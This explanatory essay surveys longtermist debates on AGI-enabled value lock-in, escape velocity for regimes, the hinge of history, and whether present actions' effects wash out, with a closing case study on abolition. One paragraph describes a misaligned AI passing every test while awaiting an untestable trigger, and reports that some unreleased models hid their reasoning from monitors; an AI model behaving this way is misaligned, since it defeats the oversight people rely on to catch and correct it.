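The economist Robin Hanson is unconvinced. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that software is already immortal in this sense, yet it "consistently rots" and the values built into it often change. Software in use decays because the world around it changes and programmers keep altering it to fit, even though the original files stay the same. Exact copying therefore solves only part of the problem, since an AI that governs a changing world also has to change.

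### Values that shift with learning

An AI that runs an institution must learn new facts and methods. Engineers may be able to keep its goals in a separate file that learning never changes. But human values seem to be tied to habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if AGI is similar, experience might gradually change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues consider this one of the less certain parts of their argument. They know of no convincing objection to completely stable goals, but cannot show that they have found every possible cause of goal drift.

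Their main remedy is to consult the unchanged original. In a hard case, the institution starts a fresh copy of the stored mind, tells it what it needs to know, and asks for a judgment. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. To check that the judgment does not depend on how someone presents the case, the institution can start several copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and have them discuss any disagreement.

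Most everyday work does not need this much care. The institution could frequently reset its AI systems to a tested state, before they had time to drift. If an AI needed years of experience, for example to design a spacecraft, copies that knew less about the project could supervise it, and would have to approve each new design. If some systems still drifted at random, a majority vote among many of them would cancel the errors.

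A system that had already turned against the institution might be harder to catch. It could behave well in every test while waiting for a signal the testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the AI more closely whenever such a signal appears, and using tools to read its intentions directly from its internal computations. Developers do not yet have tools that good. Insiders told Axios that some unreleased models had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

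But an institution that wanted permanence would have some advantages over today's AI companies. It would need only AI of roughly human ability, not superintelligence. If it had no serious rivals, it could also use methods too slow and expensive for a company in a race. These advantages help explain why Finnveden and colleagues suspect that people could solve the alignment problem. They think that if people fail to solve it and keep building more powerful AI, misaligned AI is more likely to end up in charge than human history is to continue as before.

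An institution that feared drift above all could also suppress its possible causes. It could ban its AI systems and everyone else from pursuing certain philosophical arguments, or even halt technological progress so that no new kinds of cases arose. Its values could then survive even if they were incoherent, because nobody would be free to discover the incoherence. Finnveden and colleagues concede that institutions which do pursue philosophy might all reach similar conclusions, as some default optimists hope. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could stabilise a wide variety of values.

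If AI systems can suffer or have interests, an institution that constantly resets and interrogates them might be doing them terrible harm. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave it aside because unscrupulous people could use these methods anyway.

### Enforcing the values

Suppose an institution with faithful AI systems has gained overwhelming military and economic power. Like the government that Kulveit and colleagues describe, it would have machines in place of soldiers and officials who might desert it. It could also afford to watch everyone. In 2022, eight chips with perhaps as much computing power as a human brain could be rented for ten dollars an hour, and the price of computing has long been falling, so the institution could eventually assign an AI guard to every person for a small fraction of its total output.

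Finnveden and colleagues doubt that it would have to go so far. It would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or leaving to settle space beyond its reach. Its subjects might otherwise live freely and might even be able to change the system. An institution can be stable against every change except those made in a way its founders approved, such as by a vote.

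Natural disasters would be a minor threat. Toby Ord estimates the chance that one will end civilisation or humanity this century at about 1 in 10,000. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did most of its worldwide damage by filling the air with dust that blocked the sun, but machines running on nuclear power could do without sunlight for years.

Aliens would be harder to plan for. Hanson expects that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from other civilisations in roughly a billion years, and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden and colleagues also expect a first encounter to be billions of years away and accept that it could end the institution's rule. But the objection makes little difference to the argument, because a billion years is about 200,000 times as long as recorded history, and an institution with bad values could do a great deal of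 harm in that time.

All of this is about what people could do with AGI, and Finnveden and colleagues say much less about whether anyone would. They are most confident that a society could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate. They think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years if aliens don't interfere. They also think stability might arise with little or no deliberate effort once people had stopped ageing, inventors had run out of important things to invent, and engineers could reliably give AI any goal they liked.

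### Immortal rulers and designed heirs

MacAskill's essay goes further and argues that people are fairly likely to cause lasting effects of this kind within the lifetimes of people alive today. He avoids relying on the word "lock-in" because it suggests a condition nobody can escape. An immortal dictator, for example, could change his laws whenever he liked but might never want to.

MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Advances in medicine might also let biological people live indefinitely by ending ageing. Whoever held power when AGI arrived might then hold it into the distant future.

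Hanson objects that immortality brings neither power nor stable values. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, but no bacterium has taken over the world. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries, but their values often change greatly. Individual people's values also change greatly over a lifetime, and there is no reason to think living longer would stop this.

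People might, however, acquire the means to stop it. MacAskill expects that they will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, most easily if their minds run on computers. A religious zealot could make himself permanently certain of his faith, whatever the evidence. A person who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would have no motive to reverse the choice later. Communities might also pressure their members to make themselves unable to accept views that most people find abhorrent.

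This answers Hanson's point about changing values better than his point about power. A person with unshakeable beliefs can affect the long-run future only if she also has lasting influence over other people.

Even rulers who chose to die could pass on their values exactly. MacAskill expects most new minds to be AI systems, whose designers will choose their values, and thinks parents may one day be able to choose their children's values too. He thinks the population of a future dictatorship would more likely support the regime sincerely than secretly hate its leader, because their designers would have made them that way. A leader who knew that nobody would ever rebel would not need to spy on anyone.

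Well-meaning people could do the same damage without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas. If moral progress works like this, it could end once people can choose their successors' opinions. If parents in 1700 had been able to do this, many would have passed on their acceptance of slavery.

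MacAskill gives historical evidence that rulers commonly want to entrench their values. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and about 200,000 of them died. By 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake and made everyone attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, her successor Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. Mary failed largely because her heir disagreed with her, and a ruler who could design successors would not face that obstacle.

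AGI could give even unambitious leaders a reason to seek stability. Finnveden and colleagues note that if machines think much faster than people, many wars and power struggles could happen in a single year. Human leaders might then need an unusually stable society just to stay safe for the rest of their natural lives. Once they had set up the surveillance and enforcement this required, keeping it going for another thousand years might take little extra effort.

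### Technological maturity

New technologies have often changed what people value. Farming brought people into larger groups and favoured societies with strict hierarchies. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Upheavals like these would end at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have invented every major technology. MacAskill adds that change should slow well before then, as fewer major inventions remain to be made. Advanced AI would also help leaders foresee floods and epidemics, and avoid the blunders that lost earlier leaders their power.

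Maturity would make whatever society existed at the time more likely to last, but nobody knows how far away it is. MacAskill's argument that it could come within decades depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve so quickly that many other technologies follow. He thinks there is a more than one in three chance that one will start within ten years, according to *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his essay in Forethought's newsletter.

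### Several rival powers

A reader of that summary asked what would happen if several immortal institutions had conflicting values. They might fight forever, or natural selection might favour some over others, and the future would then be no more fixed than the course of evolution. Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to remove this kind of rivalry than any other source of change, since a government with complete control over its own people can still lose a war.

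The political scientist Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the likely result an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Like Dafoe, he gives the spread of agriculture as an example. He thinks that a world government, strong coordination among states, or a large advantage for defenders over attackers could in principle prevent such a future.

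MacAskill thinks AI could bring about each of them. He thinks an intelligence explosion would probably leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all others, because even a small lead could grow very quickly. Karnofsky suggests a lead of a few months could amount to several centuries of scientific progress. Hanson doubts that AI will advance that suddenly, and he thinks MacAskill has not shown how one power could take over the world if AI advances more gradually.

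A world dictatorship would not necessarily settle the long-run outcome, since the dictator could give up power or come to better views. But MacAskill thinks this is less likely when nobody can argue with the dictator. MacAskill also fears that people who fight their way to absolute power are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic.

Rival countries might instead agree on a treaty and build AI systems to enforce it. Each would have to verify that every police and military AI on the other side was loyal to the treaty, which again requires tools for reading an AI's goals from its internal workings. Such tools, if engineers can build them, would solve the old diplomatic problem that future governments may not keep a country's promises.

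The settlement of space could make rivalry permanent but harmless, at least in military terms. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that a star system will be easier to defend than to conquer, though he is not confident. An attacker would have to send its forces across many light-years in full view, knowing only where its targets had been years earlier. The defender could surround the system with dust, because hitting even a speck at close to the speed of light causes a violent explosion. As a last resort, the defender could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to gain.

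If so, the original division of the stars might last indefinitely. Under a rule of first come, first served, whoever was strongest when settlement began would keep nearly all the resources there will ever be. An auction would favour whoever was richest. Settlement could also begin sooner than most people expect. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's energy would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. He acknowledges that fixed borders would not make everything else permanent, because ideas can spread without conquest.

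Karnofsky does not assume that competition will end. He describes three kinds of long-run future. In one, governments lock in whatever they choose. In another, military competition continues and fills the galaxy with aggressive, productive beings that do little but work. In the third, people deliberately preserve freedom and variety, and the future stays unpredictable. If all three are still possible and events this century determine which one happens, the century matters enormously even if nobody ever locks in a particular set of values. Karnofsky is "far from confident" in this reasoning, and says most of his wider case for the century's importance does not depend on it.

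His answer counts against the claim that rivalry would keep the future open forever. Unending competition might lead to much the same result no matter who started it, as technological determinists believe. The important choice would then be whether to let the competition continue.

But any authority strong enough to stop the competition could also abuse its power. In his 2022 book, MacAskill proposed that humanity should keep its options open and take centuries, if necessary, to work out what is worth doing. Hanson replies that central authorities powerful enough to protect such a period are a likely cause of lock-in. He expects values to converge much faster if regulators limit competition than if they leave it alone. MacAskill had recognised part of this difficulty, which he called the lock-in paradox. People may have to make some institutions permanent to prevent a worse and more complete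 lock-in. Neither has an easy solution, since both uncontrolled competition and the means of controlling it could permanently limit humanity's options.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler could make his power permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can ensure that they will very likely stay in office for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea in ageing research that people could start to live indefinitely before ageing is cured, as long as medicine extends their life expectancy faster than they grow older.

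Whether a regime reaches escape velocity depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If rₙ is the risk in period n, given that the regime has survived until then,

chance of keeping power for ever = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃) …

Suppose the periods are equally long and the risk in the first is 20 per cent. If the risk halves in each later period, the regime has about a 65 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If it stays at 20 per cent, that chance is zero. The chance is also zero if the risk keeps falling but falls too slowly. The middle column of the table shows such a case, a regime whose risk is 20 per cent divided by the number of the period, so that it faces 10 per cent in the second period and about 7 per cent in the third.

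| Periods survived | Risk halves each period | Risk is 20% divided by the number of the period | Risk stays at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 66% | 61% | 33% |
| 10 | 65% | 54% | 11% |
| 20 | 65% | 47% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 22% | almost 0% |
| For ever | 65% | 0% | 0% |

MacAskill states in a footnote that the general condition for a regime to last indefinitely is that its risk of ending each year shrinks faster than in inverse proportion to the time that has passed. This is demanding, because even one small risk that stays constant, such as the risk of civil war, would eventually bring down any regime.

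A regime that fails the condition could still last a very long time. In MacAskill's example, each period is twice as long as the one before. If the leaders faced a 20 per cent risk of losing power in every period, they would certainly fall eventually, but they would have a one in nine chance of lasting ten thousand years and about a one in ninety chance of lasting ten million.

The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity, and suggests that the founders of the United States may have done so. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, which has preserved those values in a modified form for about 250 years. If the United States is first to build superintelligence and designs AI-enforced institutions around those values, the founders will have influenced the far future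 in a way they would have liked. But they could not have foreseen AI, so their lasting influence would owe a good deal to luck.

Karnofsky describes another process that favours permanence. A society that has not locked anything in can still do so later, but one that has cannot easily go back. If each century brought a 1 per cent chance of permanent lock-in, the chance that a society was still free to change after 50,000 years would be less than 1 per cent. People could avoid this only by making lock-in almost impossible, which Finnveden and colleagues point out would itself be a way of stabilising society. The argument is a good reason to expect some kind of permanence eventually, but not a reason to expect it soon.

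### A third of the variance

The argument that the outcome could soon become permanent depends on when AGI arrives. When MacAskill published his essay in August 2025, the forecast on the website Metaculus was a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100. He thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI will then cause explosive technological and industrial growth. Overall, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. The one-third figure is his own judgment rather than the output of a model.

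Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread, as the average squared distance from their mean. Suppose that the future will be either good, with a value of 1, or bad, with a value of 0, and let p be the chance that it is good. Then

variance = p(1 − p)

With even odds, the variance is 0.25. Removing a third of it leaves about 0.167, which corresponds to a probability of 0.79 or 0.21. MacAskill's estimate is therefore like expecting the odds to move during this century from 50–50 to about 79–21, in one direction or the other.

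Because the estimate is an average, it also fits a century in which events either settle the matter completely or leave the odds where they are. If the chance of settling it is one in three, the expected variance also falls by a third.

But uncertainty can disappear without anyone influencing the result. When the host in the coin game lifts the cup, the variance in the player's winnings falls to zero, even though nobody has changed the winnings. Some of the uncertainty about AI may end this way. By 2100 people will probably know how hard alignment is, which is a fact about AI that they will not have chosen. Other questions may depend on accidents, such as which of two countries has better luck in a war.

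People have influence only if their actions affect which way the odds move. Suppose the odds will shift to either 79 or 21 per cent, and each is equally likely without a special effort. An effort that raised the chance of the better shift from 50 to 60 per cent would add about 0.06 to the expected value of the future. An effort that could not change that chance would add nothing, however far the odds moved during the century. MacAskill's mechanisms suggest that rulers and AI developers could do a lot of deliberate steering, but they are less informative about how much influence everyone else would have.

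### Whether this is the most influential time

MacAskill himself once gave two arguments against a similar view. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) interpreted this as the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He measured influence by how much good, in expectation, someone can do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it for later.

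One argument is about base rates. If humanity settles other stars, a trillion trillion people may be yet to come. Before looking at any evidence, a person should treat herself as a random member of that population. Her chance of being among its million most influential members is then one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in a hundred million. To raise that to one in ten, she would need evidence about ten million times as probable if she were among the most influential million as if she were not. For a well-run medical trial with a result at the usual threshold of significance, the equivalent ratio is about three.

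MacAskill thought that people who reach such a conclusion are much more likely to be mistaken than right. Current events seem more important than distant ones, and people who want more action on a risk are tempted to exaggerate it. In the third century BC, Li Si told the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin that he faced "the one moment in ten thousand ages" for unifying China. Qin unified the country, but the dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

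The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that the base-rate argument assumes humanity will survive and fill the galaxy, whereas Parfit considered the present important because humanity might not survive it. If the number of future people, N, is uncertain, the starting probability depends on the average of 1/N, and short futures contribute most to that average. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, a person's chance of being among the million most influential people still to live is at least 1 in 77,000. That is still low, but more than ten trillion times as high as one in a million trillion.

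MacAskill's other argument is that influence has grown over time and should go on growing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could raise storms and that mice came from piles of straw, and usually saw nothing wrong with slavery. He could have done more good by passing his money on to later generations than by spending it himself. People in the future will probably know much more than people do today, so passing money on should do more good now too. The money would also grow. At 5 per cent interest, an investment would be 17,000 times as large after two hundred years.

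Mogensen finds it surprising that influence should grow over time, since earlier people can affect everyone who comes after them. MacAskill gets this result by leaving out the good that people do by investing, which he defines to include time spent persuading others to become altruists. Mogensen argues that the distinction between investing and doing good directly is too unclear to support the conclusion, because almost any worthwhile action is a kind of investment for someone who mainly wants to improve the far future.

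Lock-in also limits how far anyone can extrapolate from the past. Wiser people in the future can do more good only if important decisions are still open to them. If a government makes its values permanent in 2060, its opponents in 2226 will gain little from greater wisdom and a much larger fund.

Even in 2020, MacAskill accepted that the present is very unusual. Humanity lives on one planet, where a person can reach almost everyone else at once and a given sum is a larger share of total wealth than it would be in a larger civilization. The economy is also growing at a rate that cannot last. If it grew at 2 per cent a year for ten thousand years, it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. If a few inventions determine the long-run future, people are more likely to make them during this brief period of rapid growth. He concluded that the most influential people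 might well live within the next few thousand years, but saw no strong reason to think they are alive now.

He has since changed his mind, largely because he now expects AGI much sooner. A section of his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours is headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". His earlier argument may still hold for anyone who expects AGI to take centuries or to leave society free to change. It is also consistent with an open outcome. If the most influential people are yet to be born, the future will stay open for longer, and people today can still affect it through what they leave to those people.

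## Do the effects of present action last?

People today can improve the far future only if some effects of their actions last until then. Many critics doubt that any will, because they expect accidents and the decisions of billions of later people to cancel or overtake those effects, until the world is about as good as it would have been anyway. Philosophers call this fading of an action's expected effects "washing out". Someone who accepts the objection can still think that present choices matter enormously for the next fifty years, while denying that they make a predictable difference to the long run.

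### Four conditions for a lasting difference

Tarsney lists four conditions that an action must meet to make such a difference. Suppose reformers want a constitution to protect the independence of a country's judges. The country must be significantly better off with the protection than without (importance), and the reformers must be able to make its adoption significantly more likely (tractability). Once adopted, the protection must be hard to remove (persistence). Finally, it must be true that the country would have gone without the protection for a long time if the reformers had done nothing (complement persistence). If the next government would have passed the same reform, the reformers' effect lasts only a few years, even if the protection itself lasts forever.

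Meeting some of the conditions is not enough. For example, a person who buries a piece of rustproof metal deep underground can be fairly sure that it will still be there in a million years and that it would not have been there otherwise, but nobody will be better off for it.

Tarsney thinks the most plausible doubts concern the two kinds of persistence. If people are bad at changing the world, that counts against a vaccination campaign as much as against an attempt to improve the far future, whereas rapid fading of effects counts only against the latter. His analysis leaves out actions that do not aim at a lasting state, such as speeding up economic growth.

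### A race between growth and cancellation

To find out how much fading matters, Tarsney compares two ways of giving away $1 million. One is to pay for public health programmes in poor countries. He estimates that this gift would provide 10,000 years of healthy life, based on estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which put the cost of saving a life with vitamin A supplements at about $3,000. The other is to pay for research on preventing pandemics that could wipe out humanity. He ignores any good the research does in the next thousand years and asks whether the later benefits alone would be worth more than 10,000 healthy years.

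The research makes a difference to that later period only if it changes whether a civilisation exists when the thousand years are up. Even then, the difference lasts only until some event cancels it. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, in the world where humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive from elsewhere. Either way, from then on the world is in the same state whether or not anyone paid for the research. This gives the formula

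expected value of the research = p × ∫₀ᵀ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here t = 0 is a thousand years from now, and p is the increase in the chance that a civilisation exists then. The value v(t) is how much better the world is at time t with a civilisation than without one. Cancelling events happen at a yearly rate r, so the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt). The integral adds up the value of every year until T, when the universe can no longer support life, and gives less weight to later years because the difference is less likely to have lasted until then.

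Tarsney's numbers are deliberately pessimistic. He assumes that if everyone worked only on humanity's survival for a thousand years, they could raise its chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p, the resulting increase in the chance of survival, is 2 in 100 trillion.

He has two models for v(t). In the cubic growth model, people start settling other stars at t = 0 and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, though stars are far sparser outside the Milky Way. The average star supports 300 million people. In the steady state model, humanity stays on Earth and produces as much wellbeing each year as it does today, for up to 500 million years.

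The table gives Tarsney's results as multiples of the good done by the health programmes, so a figure above 1 means the research is the better gift.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Humanity settles the stars | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

If humanity settles the stars, the research is the better option when r is below about 0.000135 a year (1 in 7,400). If humanity stays on Earth, r has to be below about 0.000000012 a year (1 in 83 million).

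In the Earth-bound case, humanity produces about 6 billion years of healthy life each year. Multiplying that by p gives 0.00012 of a year, or roughly an hour. At that rate, the research would take 83 million years to catch up with the health programmes. If humanity settles other stars, a longer wait for the first cancelling event adds both stars and years, so over much of the range, dividing r by ten multiplies the result by ten thousand.

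Tarsney thinks that 1 in 7,400 is towards the high end of plausible rates for a civilisation that has survived another thousand years, but does not consider the matter settled. He finds the Earth-bound threshold extremely demanding, but it depends heavily on his low value for p. If the $1 million lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, and the Earth eventually supported a hundred times as much wellbeing as now, the research would be the better option at any rate below about 1 in 170 a year.

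The effects also need not last for ever. With settlement and a rate of 1 in 100,000, about 99 per cent of the benefit arrives within the first million years. Tarsney suggests that people who care about the long run should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that Tarsney's model begins to cancel effects only after the first thousand years. A sceptic doubts that the effects would last even that long. The model includes everything that could go wrong during those years in p, which Tarsney derived from a guess about what all of humanity could achieve. Friedman and his co-authors add that an effect can fade without any dramatic event. Someone might teach a generation of leaders to defuse nuclear crises, but those leaders will retire, and their successors will need the same lessons.

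This criticism is fair, and it weakens the case for some projects more than others. Lessons have to be taught again, while a species that survives a threat of extinction this century does not have to survive that same threat again, only later ones.

### A billion years of compounding

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that hardly any good intention could survive for a billion years. Suppose that a donation has a 50% chance, each century, of continuing to do the good its donor hoped for. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the chance that it is still doing that good at the end is one in 2^10,000,000, a number with more than three million digits.

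He then makes much more generous assumptions. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that humanity, if it survives the next 10,000 years, almost eliminates the risk of extinction and makes good values permanent. Suppose also that from then on the chance of losing the benefit is only 1 per cent per million years. The chance that the benefit survives a thousand such periods is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. Multiplying this by the 1 per cent chance of reaching that stable condition gives about 1 in 2.3 million. This figure does not account for the chance that the donation made no difference in the first place.

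Schwitzgebel calls this the negligibility argument because he grants that an action may be more likely to help than to harm, but holds that the expected benefit is still too small to consider. He has separate arguments about infinite effects and about whether anyone can tell good actions from bad. He compares the donor with a voter in an election with ten million voters, whose vote has perhaps a one in ten million chance of deciding the result. He thinks anyone should be far less confident that an action today will lead to a trillion extra good lives in the distant future, because hundreds of billions of other people will live in the meantime, each with their own plans and each closer to that future.

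Tarsney could accept the comparison with voting, since his value for p is five million times smaller than the voter's chance. The two philosophers disagree about r. Schwitzgebel's calculations use a fixed rate, but nobody knows the rate, and averaging over the possibilities gives a very different answer. His generous case treats it as certain that the benefit has a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every million years. Someone might instead think there is one chance in ten that it has a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every hundred million years. At that slower rate, the benefit has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, so the overall chance is about 9 per cent, some two thousand times higher than in his case.

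In general, low rates dominate the average in the distant future because civilisations facing high rates would probably have ended by then. A civilisation that has lasted ten million years was most likely stable all along. Someone unsure about r should therefore expect the danger per century to fall over time, even if the true rate never changes.

This is a good answer to the claim that compounding by itself makes long-run influence negligible. It requires only that the probability of very stable outcomes is not tiny. Schwitzgebel doubts that such outcomes are likely. He says that a system of government rigid enough to last a billion years might be too inflexible to survive unforeseen problems, and that creative people would be hard to bind to their ancestors' values. The dispute then depends on how stable societies can become, which the case for AI-enforced permanence addresses.

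Schwitzgebel grants that if somebody could destroy the planet today, it would be reasonable to expect a worse future in a billion years. He also thinks that some actions may have effects that are good on balance after a thousand years, and for that reason he supports most of what longtermists recommend, including work on risks from AI. Even an improvement that disappeared after a thousand years would make the future open to a degree that matters to most people.

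### Small chances of vast payoffs

If we are uncertain about r, present action can still have large expected effects on the long run, but this expectation may depend on small probabilities of very large payoffs. Suppose, in Tarsney's example, that a person gives only a one in a thousand chance that humanity will ever settle the stars and, if it does, only a one in a thousand chance that r is as low as 1 in a million. The pandemic research is then still worth about 47 times as much as the health programmes. If she also gives a one in a million chance that each star will support the equivalent of 10^25 happy lives, run on computers powered by the star's energy, the research is worth about 160 billion times as much.

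Almost all of that value comes from outcomes she considers extremely unlikely. Tarsney estimates that the case for the research could depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Many people suspect that expected value is a bad guide at such odds. For example, a stranger could demand someone's wallet and promise a reward in return. However unlikely he is to keep the promise, he can name a reward large enough that expected value favours handing over the wallet. Philosophers call a willingness to follow expected value in such cases fanaticism, and they have not agreed on a rule that avoids it.

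Friedman and his co-authors also point out that Tarsney's calculation includes futures that are astronomically good but assumes that the remaining possibilities are not bad on average. A future with equally vast numbers of suffering minds would count just as heavily as a negative. They do not think this changes his verdict, but it makes the size of his figures hard to believe.

The worry about fanaticism is less serious for the question of whether the future is open. The million-dollar gift has a one in 50 trillion chance of having any effect partly because it is a minute share of what humanity can do, whereas the question about AI concerns everyone now able to act. When Tarsney considers humanity as a whole, his lower bound for p is one percentage point. Few people would call it fanatical to act on a chance of that size, and governments routinely spend money to reduce smaller risks. A collective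 effort would still depend on some uncertain assumptions about the distant future.

The case for preventing extinction may not depend on the distant future. Friedman and his co-authors note that extinction would also cut short the lives of everyone alive at the time. Suppose that is 7 billion people with an average of 40 years left. Tarsney mentions a much more optimistic estimate by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. At that price, $1 million would save about 28,000 years of life among people already living, more than the health programmes would.

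### Whether extinction is the exception

Some people accept that most effects of present action do not last but regard extinction as an exception, because an extinct species does not come back. They conclude that people who care about the long run should work on preventing extinction rather than on trajectory changes, which are other lasting changes in how good the future is.

In his Forethought essay on lasting effects, MacAskill replies that extinction is less final than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would eventually develop technology and rebuild civilisation. The Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which leaves time for this to happen. If no species did so, or if all life on Earth died, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle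 this part of the universe.

If both chances are exactly 50 per cent, the region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. If the newcomers' civilisation would also be about as good as a human one, preventing human extinction would be worth only a quarter as much as it otherwise would. MacAskill gives the same 75 per cent reduction as an illustration.

The reduction applies only to the very distant future. A 50 per cent chance that another species builds a new civilisation, spread evenly over 500 million years, is about 1 in 700 million a year, or only about 1 in 700 over the first million years after humans die out. For anyone who cares mainly about the next million years, human extinction is effectively permanent.

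MacAskill's other point is more important for AI. An AI that killed or disempowered everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the distant future must therefore judge that this civilisation would be worse than one controlled by people. That is a judgment about the quality of the future, which sceptics about trajectory change say nobody can predictably affect. MacAskill sees no strong reason to make this judgment but refuse to consider whether the future would go better under American or Chinese dominance.

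One could answer that an AI with strange aims would differ from any human government far more than human governments differ from one another. MacAskill acknowledges this answer but thinks that human-controlled futures also vary dramatically in value. Even if he is wrong, it follows from his argument that anyone who treats preventing AI takeover as a long-run priority must accept that more than the survival of civilisation matters in the long run.

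Tarsney considers another way survival could fail to matter, in which civilisations might last for a very long time but move between good and bad conditions, so that the good and the bad roughly cancel. Ensuring that a civilisation exists would then have a lasting effect, but the expected value of that effect would be close to zero. He thinks this is unlikely, because the good and the bad would have to balance almost exactly, but he thinks it deserves more study.

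He nevertheless suspects that changes to values and institutions fade faster than changes to survival. A later generation can repeal a law, or adopt a moral view that an earlier one did not. History provides some evidence of how often this happens.

### The abolition of slavery

Slavery was legal in much of the world for thousands of years, and today it is legal almost nowhere. If abolitionists caused this change, their campaign is among the best examples of action that lastingly improved values. But their effect lasted only as long as slavery would have continued without them, so the example depends on Tarsney's fourth condition.

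The historian Eric Williams gave an economic explanation for the abolition of slavery in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that Britain's Caribbean sugar colonies were in decline by the late eighteenth century, and that the industrialists gaining power in Britain had no interest in protecting them. If the economy was about to make slavery obsolete, campaigners brought abolition forward by a few decades at most.

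In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher disputed the supposed decline by showing that the slave colonies had become more important to British trade in the decades before Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Britain then spent heavily to stop other countries from trading in slaves. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that this campaign cost nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. A government acting only on economic interest would hardly have done that.

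Many people in Britain had long disliked slavery without organising to end it. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown argued that the American War of Independence changed this. During the war, each side used slavery to accuse the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and losing the colonies made many Britons anxious about their empire's moral reputation. Opposing the slave trade became a way to earn moral prestige. Without the war, the British campaign against the trade might have started much later or had less success, partly because American and Caribbean slaveholders would have remained in the same empire.

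Brown makes a strong case that the British movement of the 1780s was contingent, but it is harder to show that slavery would have survived into the present without it. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, before Britain had a national campaign, and enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue won their freedom by revolt in the 1790s. So many attacks on slavery within a few years might suggest a common cause that would eventually have ended it, much as simultaneous inventions suggest that someone else would have made the invention if the first inventor had not. But these events influenced one another, and Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic exchanged letters and pamphlets against slavery.

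Industrialisation alone did not make forced labour impossible. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used it on an enormous scale in the twentieth century. Without the abolitionists, legal slavery could therefore plausibly have lasted much longer, though nobody can say whether that means fifty years or several centuries. Even fifty years would have been a catastrophe for millions of people. The case is evidence that the effects of people's actions can last for generations, and possibly longer.

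### Mistrust four centuries on

Economists have tried to measure the persistence of attitudes directly. Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, asked whether people trust others less today if slave traders heavily raided their ancestors. The trade lasted more than four hundred years. Nunn (2011), in *Empirical Evidence on the Long-Term Impacts of Africa’s Slave Trades*, estimates that traders took about 12.7 million people across the Atlantic and another 1.1 million across the Indian Ocean.

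The way people were enslaved gives a reason to expect mistrust. Early slavers mostly captured people in wars and raids, but later people also sold their neighbours and relatives. In the 1840s the missionary Sigismund Koelle asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had lost their freedom. Just over 40 per cent said they had been kidnapped, and almost 20 per cent said relatives or friends had sold them. In such conditions, parents who taught their children to be suspicious may have protected them.

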